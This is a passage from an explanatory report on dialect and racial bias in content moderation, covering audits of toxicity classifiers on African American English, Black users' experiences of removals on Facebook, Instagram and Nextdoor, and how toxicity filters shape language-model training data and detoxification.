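Dialect could still be a serious problem for the people who use it. If 2% of the harmless texts were in AAE and dialect caused 7% of the wrongful flags, an AAE text would be at least three and a half times as likely as the average text to be wrongly flagged. Hartmann and colleagues didn't count the harmless texts in dialect, so the real ratio is unknown. ToxiGen probably contains little AAE, since a language model wrote much of it. The categories also overlap. For example, a friendly AAE greeting with a reclaimed slur fits three of them. When the two researchers coded the same texts separately, their agreement was 0.61,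 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The end of Perspective

The results for Perspective will soon describe a discontinued service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February 2026 and won't help existing users move to another service. It attributed the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

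Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its customers included the New York Times. Websites that still depend on it need a replacement within weeks, but the audits of Perspective do not show whether a replacement would treat AAE better or worse. Researchers will also be unable to repeat those audits with new texts once the service has closed.

### The same prompt in two dialects

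Hartmann and colleagues' datasets can't isolate the effect of dialect, because the AAE texts in them also differ from the others in content. A paired test holds the message constant. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran such a test on filters that check prompts for image generators. They began with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts in SAE and had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in AAE and four other dialects.

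They tested two filters made for image generators, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and the OpenAI moderation service that Hartmann and colleagues had audited two years earlier.

| Filter | False positive rate, SAE | False positive rate, AAE | Miss rate, SAE | Miss rate, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 11.9% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 62.7% | 47.6% |
| OpenAI | 0.2% | 0.1% | 70.0% | 73.1% |

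NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, wrongly flagged harmless prompts about twice as often when they were in AAE, but it also missed far fewer toxic ones. AAE raised its scores whatever the prompt was about, much like lowering the threshold for AAE users. LatentGuard showed the same pattern, with a smaller effect on harmless prompts.

OpenAI's service erred the other way. It caught 30.0% of the toxic prompts in SAE and 26.9% in AAE, so translating the prompts into AAE reduced the number it caught by about a tenth. Of the 2,400 harmless prompts, it flagged about five in SAE and two in AAE. The disparity here is under-protection, which a test that counted only wrongful flags would have missed.

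Kim and colleagues' test does not show that OpenAI's service no longer over-flags AAE. Its harmless prompts were captions for ordinary photographs, such as an unmade bed or a boy on a skateboard, which hardly any filter should flag. The captions left out the reclaimed slurs and swearing that AAE posts on social media can contain, which are the vocabulary most likely to be wrongly flagged. In the 2024 audit, the same company's service wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, and the n-word contributed heavily to those errors.

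NSFW-T's false positive rate rose to 43.8% for Chicano English, stayed the same for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters mistake the features of marginalised dialects for toxicity, but the result for Jamaican English doesn't fit that explanation well. OpenAI's service detected a smaller share of toxic content in dialects of German and Arabic, as it did in AAE. Its detection rate was 7.7 percentage points lower for Bavarian than for standard German, and 2.5 points lower for Egyptian Arabic than for Modern Standard Arabic.

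### Testing whether typos have the same effect

A filter trained mostly on SAE might react to AAE only because the text is unfamiliar, as it would to typos. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random spelling mistakes to the SAE prompts.

To decide how many typos to add, the researchers used CLIP, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding. Texts that CLIP treats as similar have similar embeddings. For each prompt, the researchers measured the distance between the embeddings of the SAE original and its AAE version. They then added typos to the original until its embedding had moved equally far, and ran the filters on the misspelled prompts. They did this five times with different random typos and averaged the results.

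| Change from SAE, in percentage points | AAE | Matched typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false positive rate | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| LatentGuard, false positive rate | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| OpenAI, share of toxic prompts caught | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

Typos explain none of the increase for NSFW-T, but they can account for more than a third of the drop in OpenAI's detection rate and nearly three-quarters of LatentGuard's extra false positives. The control therefore provides strong evidence of dialect bias for NSFW-T, moderate evidence for OpenAI's service, and hardly any for LatentGuard's false positives.

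The control can't separate dialect from slang that the translation introduced. In one SAE prompt, a boy on a skateboard does a "dynamic jump trick". GPT-5.4 changed this to "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. "Sick" in this sense is general slang, and "and stuff" isn't particularly AAE either. A filter trained to detect disturbing images could plausibly react to the word "sick". Some of the increase may therefore come from how GPT-5.4 represents AAE rather than from the dialect itself.

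No AAE speaker wrote or checked the prompts, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to translate every dialect prompt back into SAE, and found negligible differences from the originals in toxicity and meaning. This check would catch a prompt whose meaning had changed but probably not one with added slang, because a good translator would turn "a sick jump trick" back into something like "an impressive jump trick".

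Kim and colleagues also found that, without any safety system, the image generator Stable Diffusion was no more likely to produce toxic pictures from AAE prompts than from SAE ones. With a safety system called PromptGuard, the picture matched a harmless request noticeably worse for 43.6% of AAE prompts, compared with 20.2% of SAE prompts. But the increase was almost as large for Indian English, which the text filters had treated much like SAE. The researchers call this measure coarse, and a blurred picture or a change of style can also cause a poor match.

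They attribute the text filters' bias to training data with too little dialect. In a separate experiment, retraining one filter on balanced data removed the gap.

### Older classifiers and fifty dialects

Old classifiers stay available long after researchers have pointed out their faults. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a free model trained on comments Jigsaw released for a competition. Ghimire used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect detector to select 10,000 tweets probably written in AAE and 10,000 probably written in SAE.

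The AAE tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, 1.9 times the SAE average of 0.148. Their average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high, at 0.046 compared with 0.005, though both scores are low. At every threshold between the extremes, toxic-bert flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets than of the SAE tweets.

Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some surely weren't. The tweets also differed in content, so swearing could explain part of the gap, as it could in the earlier studies. The distribution of the scores fits that explanation. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, but the average was 0.279, so a minority with very high scores must have pulled it up. Most of these high-scoring tweets may contain swear words or slurs, but Ghimire didn't check.

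The makers of toxic-bert now recommend a successor, Detoxify, which Ghimire didn't test. Detoxify reacted strongly to "Cant fuhgit you" in Resende and colleagues' study.

Dialect can also affect moderation systems that look for false information. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems that classify claims as real or fake. The study used grammatical rules to convert texts from nine existing datasets into 50 dialects of English, including varieties of AAE. One rule changes "will join forces" to "finna join forces". The rules come from an atlas of features that linguists have documented in each dialect, so this approach avoids slang invented by a language model. But it produces some sentences that few speakers of any dialect would write, such as one that begins "Our democracys are".

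Converting human-written texts to dialect lowered performance by 1.4% to 3.6%, but AI-written texts showed no such loss. The largest losses were for Maltese English, Australian vernacular English and the English of southeast England. White people speak all three, so worse performance on a dialect isn't always a racial disparity.

Lucas and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision with the share of fake claims caught. A lower F1 can mean that a detector flags more true posts, misses more false ones, or both. These errors affect AAE speakers very differently, so the main result can't be counted as evidence of either over-flagging or under-protection.

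The language models in this test did worse than the smaller classifiers. The best language model, judging claims without special training, reached an F1 of 78.3% on dialect texts, compared with 96.6% for the best classifier trained for the task. Some language models lost up to 27% of their performance when the text was in dialect. Replacing a trained classifier with a general-purpose language model doesn't by itself make moderation more robust to dialect.

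### Language models that know who is speaking

Language models can use context better than toxicity classifiers, which usually receive only the text of a post. A language model can also process the platform's policy, the rest of the conversation and the author's profile, including, for some models, the profile picture.

Thomas Davidson, who led two of the studies of tweet datasets, examined how such models use this information. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) gave models a hate speech policy and showed them simulated social media posts. The posts varied in features such as whether they contained a slur and who appeared to have written them. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher work out how much a feature affects decisions by comparing posts with and without it. Davidson compared the models' decisions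 with those of 1,854 people.

The larger and more advanced models took context into account, and their decisions closely matched people's. Davidson also found widespread biases related to the author's demographic group and to particular words, especially in smaller models. Davidson's related paper, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, covers one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's decisions matched people's particularly well on reclaimed slurs, reflecting the norm that members of a marginalised group may use a slur that others may not.

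GPT-4o could distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses of a slur when it was given information about the author. This result is the strongest evidence that newer systems can avoid the old mistake of flagging a reclaimed slur regardless of who uses it.

To use that ability, however, a platform would have to let its system guess users' race from names and photographs, then treat identical posts differently according to the guess. Black users with no photograph would gain nothing. Davidson found that instructions in the prompt could make the models more sensitive to context, but that none could make them ignore it altogether, so a platform can't apply the same rule to everyone simply by telling the model to disregard who is speaking.

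Agreement with human judges is also an unreliable measure of a model's accuracy when the judges misread AAE. Sap and colleagues found that people rated AAE tweets as more offensive when they weren't told the dialect. A model that agreed perfectly with those people would make the same mistakes.

Language models also differ in how they treat slurs. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared moderation systems from several companies on 1.3 million generated sentences, as described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Some systems flagged a slur even in a positive sentence, while others gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether a platform flags a friendly greeting that contains a slur therefore depends on which model it uses.

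### Prejudice about dialect and race

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three smaller language models to rate toxicity in many dialects and languages. On average, the models reported that dialect had influenced their judgement in 23% of cases for standard English and 62% for a group of dialects from the southeastern United States. The researchers still concluded that the models' judgements were consistent across dialects. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, so the consistency of the ratings should count for more than these reports.

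A language model that rates toxicity consistently across dialects could still be prejudiced in other decisions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, meaning that the dialect is enough to trigger the prejudice without any mention of race. These decisions were about people, not about whether to remove their posts, and a model could be biased against AAE speakers without flagging more of what they write. But the finding means that a language model can judge people less favourably for using AAE, so anyone who uses one as a moderator should check whether this bias affects its moderation decisions.

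Stating a person's race can also distort a model's answers. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, tested four open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and the LLaVA project. They asked each model how offensive a person of a given race and gender would find each of 1,500 texts, then repeated the question with different races. The models, especially Google's Gemma 3, answered "very offensive" much more often when the imagined rater was Black. When the researchers showed a photograph of the rater instead of stating the race, the differences were smaller but didn't disappear.

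The prompts asked about Black readers, but Kamruzzaman and Kim summarise the result as harsher treatment of texts "attributed to a Black persona", which sounds as if the models penalised Black authors. The experiment reveals a stereotype that Black people take offence more easily, and it has no direct bearing on whose posts a system would remove.

Companies might try to fix racial bias in moderation by asking a language model to judge posts as a Black reader would, which would be cheaper than hiring annotators who know AAE. Kamruzzaman and Kim compared language models' answers with ratings from people of different racial groups. The models agreed less with Black raters than with Asian raters, and telling a model the rater's race and gender rarely improved agreement.

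## What happens to Black users on platforms

A classifier's score affects users only when a platform acts on it. The audits measured only scores or flags, because the researchers could not see which posts a platform later removed, who had written them or how those people responded. Platforms have much of that information, but they do not publish error rates by dialect or race.

Evidence about what happens to Black users comes from posts on a neighbourhood platform, surveys of users, and internal Facebook research that employees disclosed. There is fairly strong evidence that both software and people flag posts describing racism too often. The evidence that Black users unfairly lose accounts is weaker. None of this research measured AAE, so the claim that platforms remove harmless posts because of their dialect still rests on the audits and on the assumption that platforms use similar systems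 in similar ways.

### Accounts of racism on a neighbourhood platform

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024), by the psychologist Cinoo Lee and colleagues, tested five common moderation systems on real posts from a social media platform for neighbours. Large online platforms made the systems, some of which were language models that were new at the time. The systems disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism.

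Accounts of racism usually describe something bad, but their negative tone alone is unlikely to explain why algorithms flag them more. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (2023), compared accounts of racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences that had nothing to do with race. Both algorithms and people censored the accounts of discrimination more. The comparison doesn't show whether a word for a racial group, a quoted slur or the accusation itself triggered the flags. The result fits Hartmann and colleagues' finding that posts describing or criticising hatred made up a substantial share of wrongful flags.

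The researchers ran the algorithms themselves, so the flags show how those systems classify such posts, not how many posts the platform deleted. The evidence about human users is closer to everyday moderation. Users also disproportionately flagged descriptions of racism for removal, so a platform can't solve the problem just by replacing software with people. A system trained on users' reports could learn the same bias.

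A case on Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, involved people rather than software. Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, criticised what she called "racists on Nextdoor" for their comments about protests. Within hours, community leads had flagged her comment as breaking the civility rules, and she told BuzzFeed News that Nextdoor suspended her for 48 hours. Her comment mocked the people it criticised, so a moderator could have found it uncivil without objecting to its subject. Cases like hers are hard to judge individually, so a comparison across many posts is more informative.

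In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that just witnessing this kind of suppression made Black Americans view the community, and their place in it, more negatively. A removal can therefore affect people who did not write the post. The experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a survey would be, but it measured people's views, not whether they later posted less or left.

The researchers also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. Some of the flagging therefore depends on how people understand the rules, which a platform can easily reword. Reframing might also work on a language model that receives the guidelines in its instructions, but the reported effect is on people's behaviour.

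Nextdoor has also tried to change its users' behaviour. Its chief executive at the time, Sarah Friar, apologised to Black users who did not feel welcome on the app. According to WLRN, the company enlisted the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, who supervised Lee's thesis, to help slow down commenting and so reduce racial profiling.

### Removals that users reported

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults, 250 of them Black, whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra participants who were racial minorities, transgender or conservative, so the totals do not describe Americans in general.

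Sixteen percent of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of White participants. After adjustment for gender, sexual orientation, age, income, education and politics, Black participants' odds of having lost an account were 2.5 times those of White participants (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.2).

The result for posts was less clear. Black participants' odds of having had a post removed were 1.4 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 2.06, so the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's summary states that Black people had both content and accounts removed more often, but the survey did not establish this for content. The survey did not show that the rates were equal either, since the interval includes a doubling of the odds.

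A second survey asked people who had lost a post or an account to describe what happened. The researchers analysed 207 responses from people who were Black, transgender or conservative. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost content about racial justice or racism, compared with two of the 107 others. One said that Facebook had removed a post about George Floyd's murder as hate speech. Another had written that White people should confront their racist friends and relatives.

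Racism was therefore a distinctive subject of the Black participants' removed content, but far from the most common one. Twenty-one of them had lost political content, and eleven had posted nudity or other adult content that did break the platform's rules. The comparison rests on only 13 people who lost content about racism, and it leaves out White users who were neither transgender nor conservative.

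Self-reports have further limits. Haimson and colleagues could not confirm that any of the removals had happened. They asked only about removals that people disagreed with, so a group that accepted platforms' decisions more readily would appear to have had fewer removals. They also ran the survey in autumn 2020, after Floyd's murder and during an election campaign, when people were posting more than usual about race and politics. About two-thirds of the participants who had lost content thought the platform had removed it, but users can rarely tell whether software or an employee made the decision.

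The answers from conservatives show why a high removal rate does not prove bias. Among self-described conservatives, 21% had lost an account, a larger share than among Black participants. Haimson and colleagues concluded that conservatives' removed content had often broken the rules, while Black participants' removed content about racism usually followed the rules or fell into a grey area. They relied on participants' descriptions and did not see the posts, which would be needed to check their judgement. They also disclosed that they were all politically liberal and that none of them was Black.

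### A racial bias test at Instagram

In 2019, Facebook researchers studied an automated system for disabling Instagram accounts, and NBC News reported their findings the following year. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, employees told NBC that users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to have their accounts disabled than users who seemed to be White.

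According to Haimson and colleagues, the figure concerned rules that Facebook was still proposing. Employees said that managers told the researchers to stop studying the subject and not to share their findings with colleagues. Business Insider reported that Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the system and blocked staff from researching its racial biases.

If the employees' account is right, Facebook tested proposed rules for racial bias, then prevented a test of the revised rules it released. The revisions may have removed the disparity, left it unchanged or made it worse.

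Facebook said the researchers had used a flawed method, and Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research. However, more than half a dozen current and former employees told NBC that managers had repeatedly dismissed internal research on racial bias in moderation.

Even if the method was sound, the 50% figure does not show how many Black users wrongly lost accounts. Suppose the system disabled 15 of every 1,000 accounts belonging to Black users and 10 of every 1,000 belonging to White users. If all the disabled accounts had broken the rules, none were disabled wrongly. If five of the 15 had not broken the rules but all ten of the others had, mistakes would explain the whole gap. The published reports do not include the figures needed to distinguish these cases.

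### Facebook's race-blind rules

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have made some of Facebook's removals, because the rules required them. Until late 2020, Facebook's hate speech rules were "race-blind", so contempt for White people counted the same as contempt for Black people. People describing discrimination may criticise White people, and the company's algorithms often removed such posts automatically, according to a Washington Post article quoted by Nieman Lab (2020).

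Carolyn Wysinger, a high school teacher and activist, shared a post about the actor Liam Neeson with a comment that began "White men are so fragile". She said Facebook deleted it within fifteen minutes and threatened her with a 72-hour ban if she posted it again, according to EFF's *Proving Their Point*. A reviewer who applied the race-blind rule literally could have called the deletion correct, and Meta's precision figure would then not have counted it as a mistake. A dialect test would also have missed the problem, because Wysinger wrote in Standard American English.

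Facebook was also failing to remove attacks on Black people. In a 2021 article carried by the Press Herald, the Washington Post described internal documents about a two-year project on the "worst of the worst" hate speech. Facebook researchers had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers also visited White conservatives in Southern states, who held similar views.

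The software mostly caught expressions of contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority directed at White people and men. These made up roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to removal, according to a document from April 2020, though the period this covers is unclear. Facebook had said publicly in 2019 that its algorithms proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech.

Software can catch most hateful comments overall and still protect one group poorly. Suppose users post 760 hateful comments about White people or men and 240 about Black people, and the software catches 720 of the former and 80 of the latter. It has caught 80% of the total, and 90% of what it caught was about White people or men, but it has missed two-thirds of the comments about Black people.

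Facebook's caution over reclaimed slurs made under-protection worse. The company did not let its algorithms delete many slurs automatically, because the algorithms could not easily recognise positive or colloquial uses. This would have spared some friendly greetings of the kind that toxicity classifiers flag, but it also spared attacks containing the same words. The audits' results for reclaimed slurs may not apply to Facebook in those years, since a high score for a slur did not necessarily lead to automatic deletion.

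In December 2019 the researchers proposed a narrower system that would automatically remove hate speech only if it attacked Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. Facebook would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other posts for human review. The researchers hoped to add more groups after retraining the algorithm.

Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes in February 2020. People familiar with the debate said the leaders thought the plan protected too few groups. For example, it would have ended automatic deletion of comments attacking Mexicans or women. A document written for Kaplan also warned that "conservative partners" might object.

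The leaders did agree to stop automatically removing comments about White people, men and Americans. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported the change in December 2020, when the work was at an early stage (*Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, 2020). Facebook confirmed it and said that its systems would prioritize slurs against Black people, gay people and other historically targeted groups (Inquirer Technology, *Facebook changing 'race-blind' hate speech policy*, 2020).

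This change probably spared some comments like Wysinger's from automatic deletion, but it would not by itself have helped the software find more attacks on Black people. People familiar with the project told the Post that Facebook's half-measures left minority users more likely to encounter racist language.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of some hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. The first example fits the proposal as the Press Herald article describes it, but the second does not, because the proposal covered multiracial people. Stone also said that Facebook had reduced hate speech to 0.03% of content, but a platform-wide average does not show how much hate speech Black users see.

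The dispute is partly about what equal treatment means. Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, argues that identical rules produce unequal harm when the abuse aimed at people of colour is more severe. Facebook's research supports the premise that this abuse is more severe. But the company's leaders reasonably objected to the proposed remedy because women and Mexicans would have lost an existing protection. Facebook could have avoided that loss by improving detection of attacks on Black people before narrowing other protections, if its engineers were able to.

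### Missing error rates

In November 2021 Meta said it was looking into whether its platforms treated users differently by race. Its vice president of civil rights, Roy Austin Jr., said many people in marginalised communities felt that their experience was different, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021). Meta had earlier told the leader of its civil rights audit that it did not record which groups hate speech targeted, although its researchers had gathered some such data.

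Meta could calculate error rates by race or dialect if it sorted a sample of posts by group and had people who understand AAE judge which ones were harmless. Outsiders would need access to the removed posts to repeat the work. Sorting appeals the same way would show whether Black users are less likely to get a wrongful removal reversed.

It is also unknown how much the older evidence applies to current systems. The Facebook documents and Haimson and colleagues' surveys describe moderation between 2019 and 2020, before Meta began to replace human reviewers with language models. Those models may classify descriptions of racism more accurately than the older software did, but the language models that Lee and colleagues tested still flagged such descriptions disproportionately.

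### Lost speech, reach and income

Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) note that people who have experienced racism can get benefits from posting about it that are hard to find elsewhere. Removing a post can take away those benefits and hide evidence. In 2017 Facebook suspended the writer Ijeoma Oluo after she posted screenshots of threats and racist comments she had received on the platform.

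Platforms correct some of these mistakes. In 2016 Facebook removed a post by the activist Shaun King and suspended his profile, then restored both and apologised. The company told Fortune (2016) that its team processed millions of reports a week and sometimes got things wrong. This suggests that the mistake came from human review of user reports, and a classifier may not have been involved.

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Black TikTok users have said that the platform hides their posts, especially those about race or Black Lives Matter, and some Black creators have sued platforms over how the companies treat such content. A fall in views alone is weak evidence that a platform is suppressing a post, because a recommendation system can show a post to fewer people for many reasons. Thakur cites research by Lee and colleagues to support the claim that moderation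 systems may downrank posts about racism, but the main finding of that research concerned flags for removal, not reach.

*New report finds asymmetry in social media moderation favors dominant groups* (Hendrix, 2021) describes research by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University. The institute found that platforms often removed marginalised groups' content en masse, while more powerful people and groups got warning labels or temporarily lost advertising income. A warning label can do less damage than removal because it leaves the post up for people who choose to read it.

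Lost income is harder to attribute to moderation. Creators who earn money from views or sponsorship can lose it when a platform limits their reach, and they can lose their whole audience if they lose their account. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) cites a study by the public relations firm MSL that found a racial pay gap in influencer marketing. But brands decide what to pay influencers, so that gap could exist even if platforms moderated perfectly. Nobody can estimate how much moderation contributes to unequal earnings without knowing which creators wrongly lost reach and what they would otherwise have earned.

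### Self-censorship and exposure to abuse

Users also change what they post to avoid removal. Many Black activists think twice before posting on Facebook or limit who can see their posts, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook while black*, a summary of reporting by USA Today. Others replace words with slang or emojis, or keep back-up accounts in case Facebook suspends them. Haimson and colleagues point out that these workarounds burden the people who need them. The workarounds may also fail. One participant in their survey believed that Facebook also penalised "yt people", a disguised spelling of "white people".

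Platforms' removal figures exclude self-censorship. A user who deletes a draft about racism has lost speech although the platform removed nothing, and self-censorship could even reduce the number of wrongful removals. The evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts, which show that it happens but not how common it is.

The activists in the Benton Institute's summary also complained that Facebook rarely acted when they repeatedly reported racial slurs, threats and harassment. An internal Facebook report from August 2020 offers some support for this. Among US users who repeatedly posted hate speech and also regularly shared misinformation, 99% remained active on the site, according to the Daily Maverick. The figure covers hate speech of every kind, so it doesn't show how Facebook handled attacks on Black people in particular.

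Surveys suggest that Black Americans see a lot of racism online. *The Impacts of Social Media Use and Online Racial Discrimination*, a survey of Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that Black Americans reported experiencing and witnessing more online discrimination than Asian Americans, whom the researchers had expected to report the most. Black Americans also reported the worst mental health of any group in the survey.

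Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't establish that online racism caused their poor mental health. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* describes how each could influence the other, since young adults who already have suicidal thoughts may spend more time online. Better moderation would reduce exposure to abuse, but these surveys can't show how much it would improve anyone's health.

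Abuse can also drive people out of public discussion. Malkia Cyril, a Black activist who ran two Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook in 2016, stopped managing them after relentless harassment that included death threats. Black women may face both abuse and wrongful removal. The title of the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Algorithmic misogynoir in content moderation practice* (2021) refers to algorithmic practices that harm Black women in particular.

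People also disagree about how much a platform should remove. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how different groups rated identical comments. Black participants had a 35% predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal and Asian participants 39%, both higher than for White participants. A system trained mainly on White people's decisions would therefore leave up more of what Black users want removed. Lowering the removal threshold for everyone to correct this would take down more of Black users' harmless posts.

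The number of Black adults using Facebook each month in the United States fell by 2.7% in one month, to 17.3 million, according to an internal report from February 2021. Facebook had been warned in an earlier internal study that Black users might leave because of how it applied its hate speech policy. But moderation may not have been the main reason for the decline, since Facebook's researchers also found that TikTok was attracting younger Black users.

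## Toxicity filters on training text and chatbot output

Companies that build language models also use toxicity classifiers, or simple lists of forbidden words, to choose training text and make the models' output less offensive. Users can't see this filtering, and nobody gets a notice when a filter drops a web page from the training text. These filters could still affect moderation, since platforms such as Meta now use language models to judge posts.

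A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it to give better answers, often using a second model, called a reward model, that scores each answer. Bias against AAE can enter at either stage, or later if the developer filters or steers the finished model's output.

### Web pages removed before training

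The best-documented case is C4, a collection of 365 million web pages that researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They deleted every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to keep these words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "sex" and the n-word spelled with a final "-a".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist filter. They assigned each page to its most likely dialect with the detector that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on tweets.

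| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the word list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed pages about science, medicine, law and politics as well as pornography. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, the largely sexual topics accounted for only 31% of them.

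The word list explains only part of the shortage of AAE in C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that AAE pages made up 0.11% of C4 without the word list and 0.07% with it, so AAE was already rare before the list was applied. Other cleaning steps may have contributed, such as the removal of pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be in English. Everyday AAE is also mostly spoken, and transcripts of it are rare online.

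More recent collections contain similarly little AAE. Deas and colleagues examined 12 public collections and found that AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the main ones. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, had 0.0009%.

These figures are uncertain because the detector often mistook other text for AAE. Three AAE speakers read 1,054 C4 pages that it had identified as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the pages to which the detector had assigned a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had assigned a probability above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could be less than half of those reported, unless the detector also missed many pages that contain AAE.

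The same weakness affects the 42% removal rate, since some of the deleted "AAE" pages probably weren't AAE. However, Deas and colleagues also found some separate support for the finding. They used software that detects grammatical features of AAE, such as a missing "is" or several negatives in one clause, and filtering with the word list had made every feature the software detects less frequent.

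Some of the remaining AAE poorly reflects how people speak. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 pages with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those pages did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements. About 12% of the pages that the detector identified as AAE shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. A model could learn a caricature of the dialect from such pages, even if there were many more of them.

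Developers now often replace word lists with classifiers that rate a page's quality or toxicity. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than White-aligned ones. The two groups of pages also differed in content and length, because the test was not paired. The researchers used only pages whose dialect the detector had identified with at least 80% confidence, but fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range had turned out to contain AAE. Some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms.

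Outsiders can't repeat these measurements on the training text of most commercial models. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that developers now tend not to release their filters or the results. The toxicity classifiers that developers use have often been proprietary products, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024).

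Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on recent web pages and compared how often each one removed sentences naming different groups of people. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Perspective removed about 0.1% for every group. The test did not cover dialect, but it shows that bias in one filter does not reliably predict bias in another.

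### Making a model's output less toxic

Language models trained on web text sometimes produce slurs and threats, and developers have several ways to "detoxify" the models. The main experiments on how this affects African American English (AAE) date from 2021 and used models much smaller and less capable than current ones, so their numbers are out of date.

The experiments measure how well a model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

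*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tests four ways to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity, so they could pick up any bias in those labels.

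Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless AAE tweets as on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. As researchers increased the strength of one steering method, GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. That figure comes from an extreme setting, but the gap widened with every method whose perplexity they measured.

They also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but made the continuations worse, especially after AAE prompts. For example, crowdworkers chose GeDi's continuation as the more relevant one only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. This result is less certain than the one for toxicity, because people who don't know AAE may misjudge continuations in it.

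In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of filtering training text. They trained one model on C4 and others on versions that excluded pages Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages.

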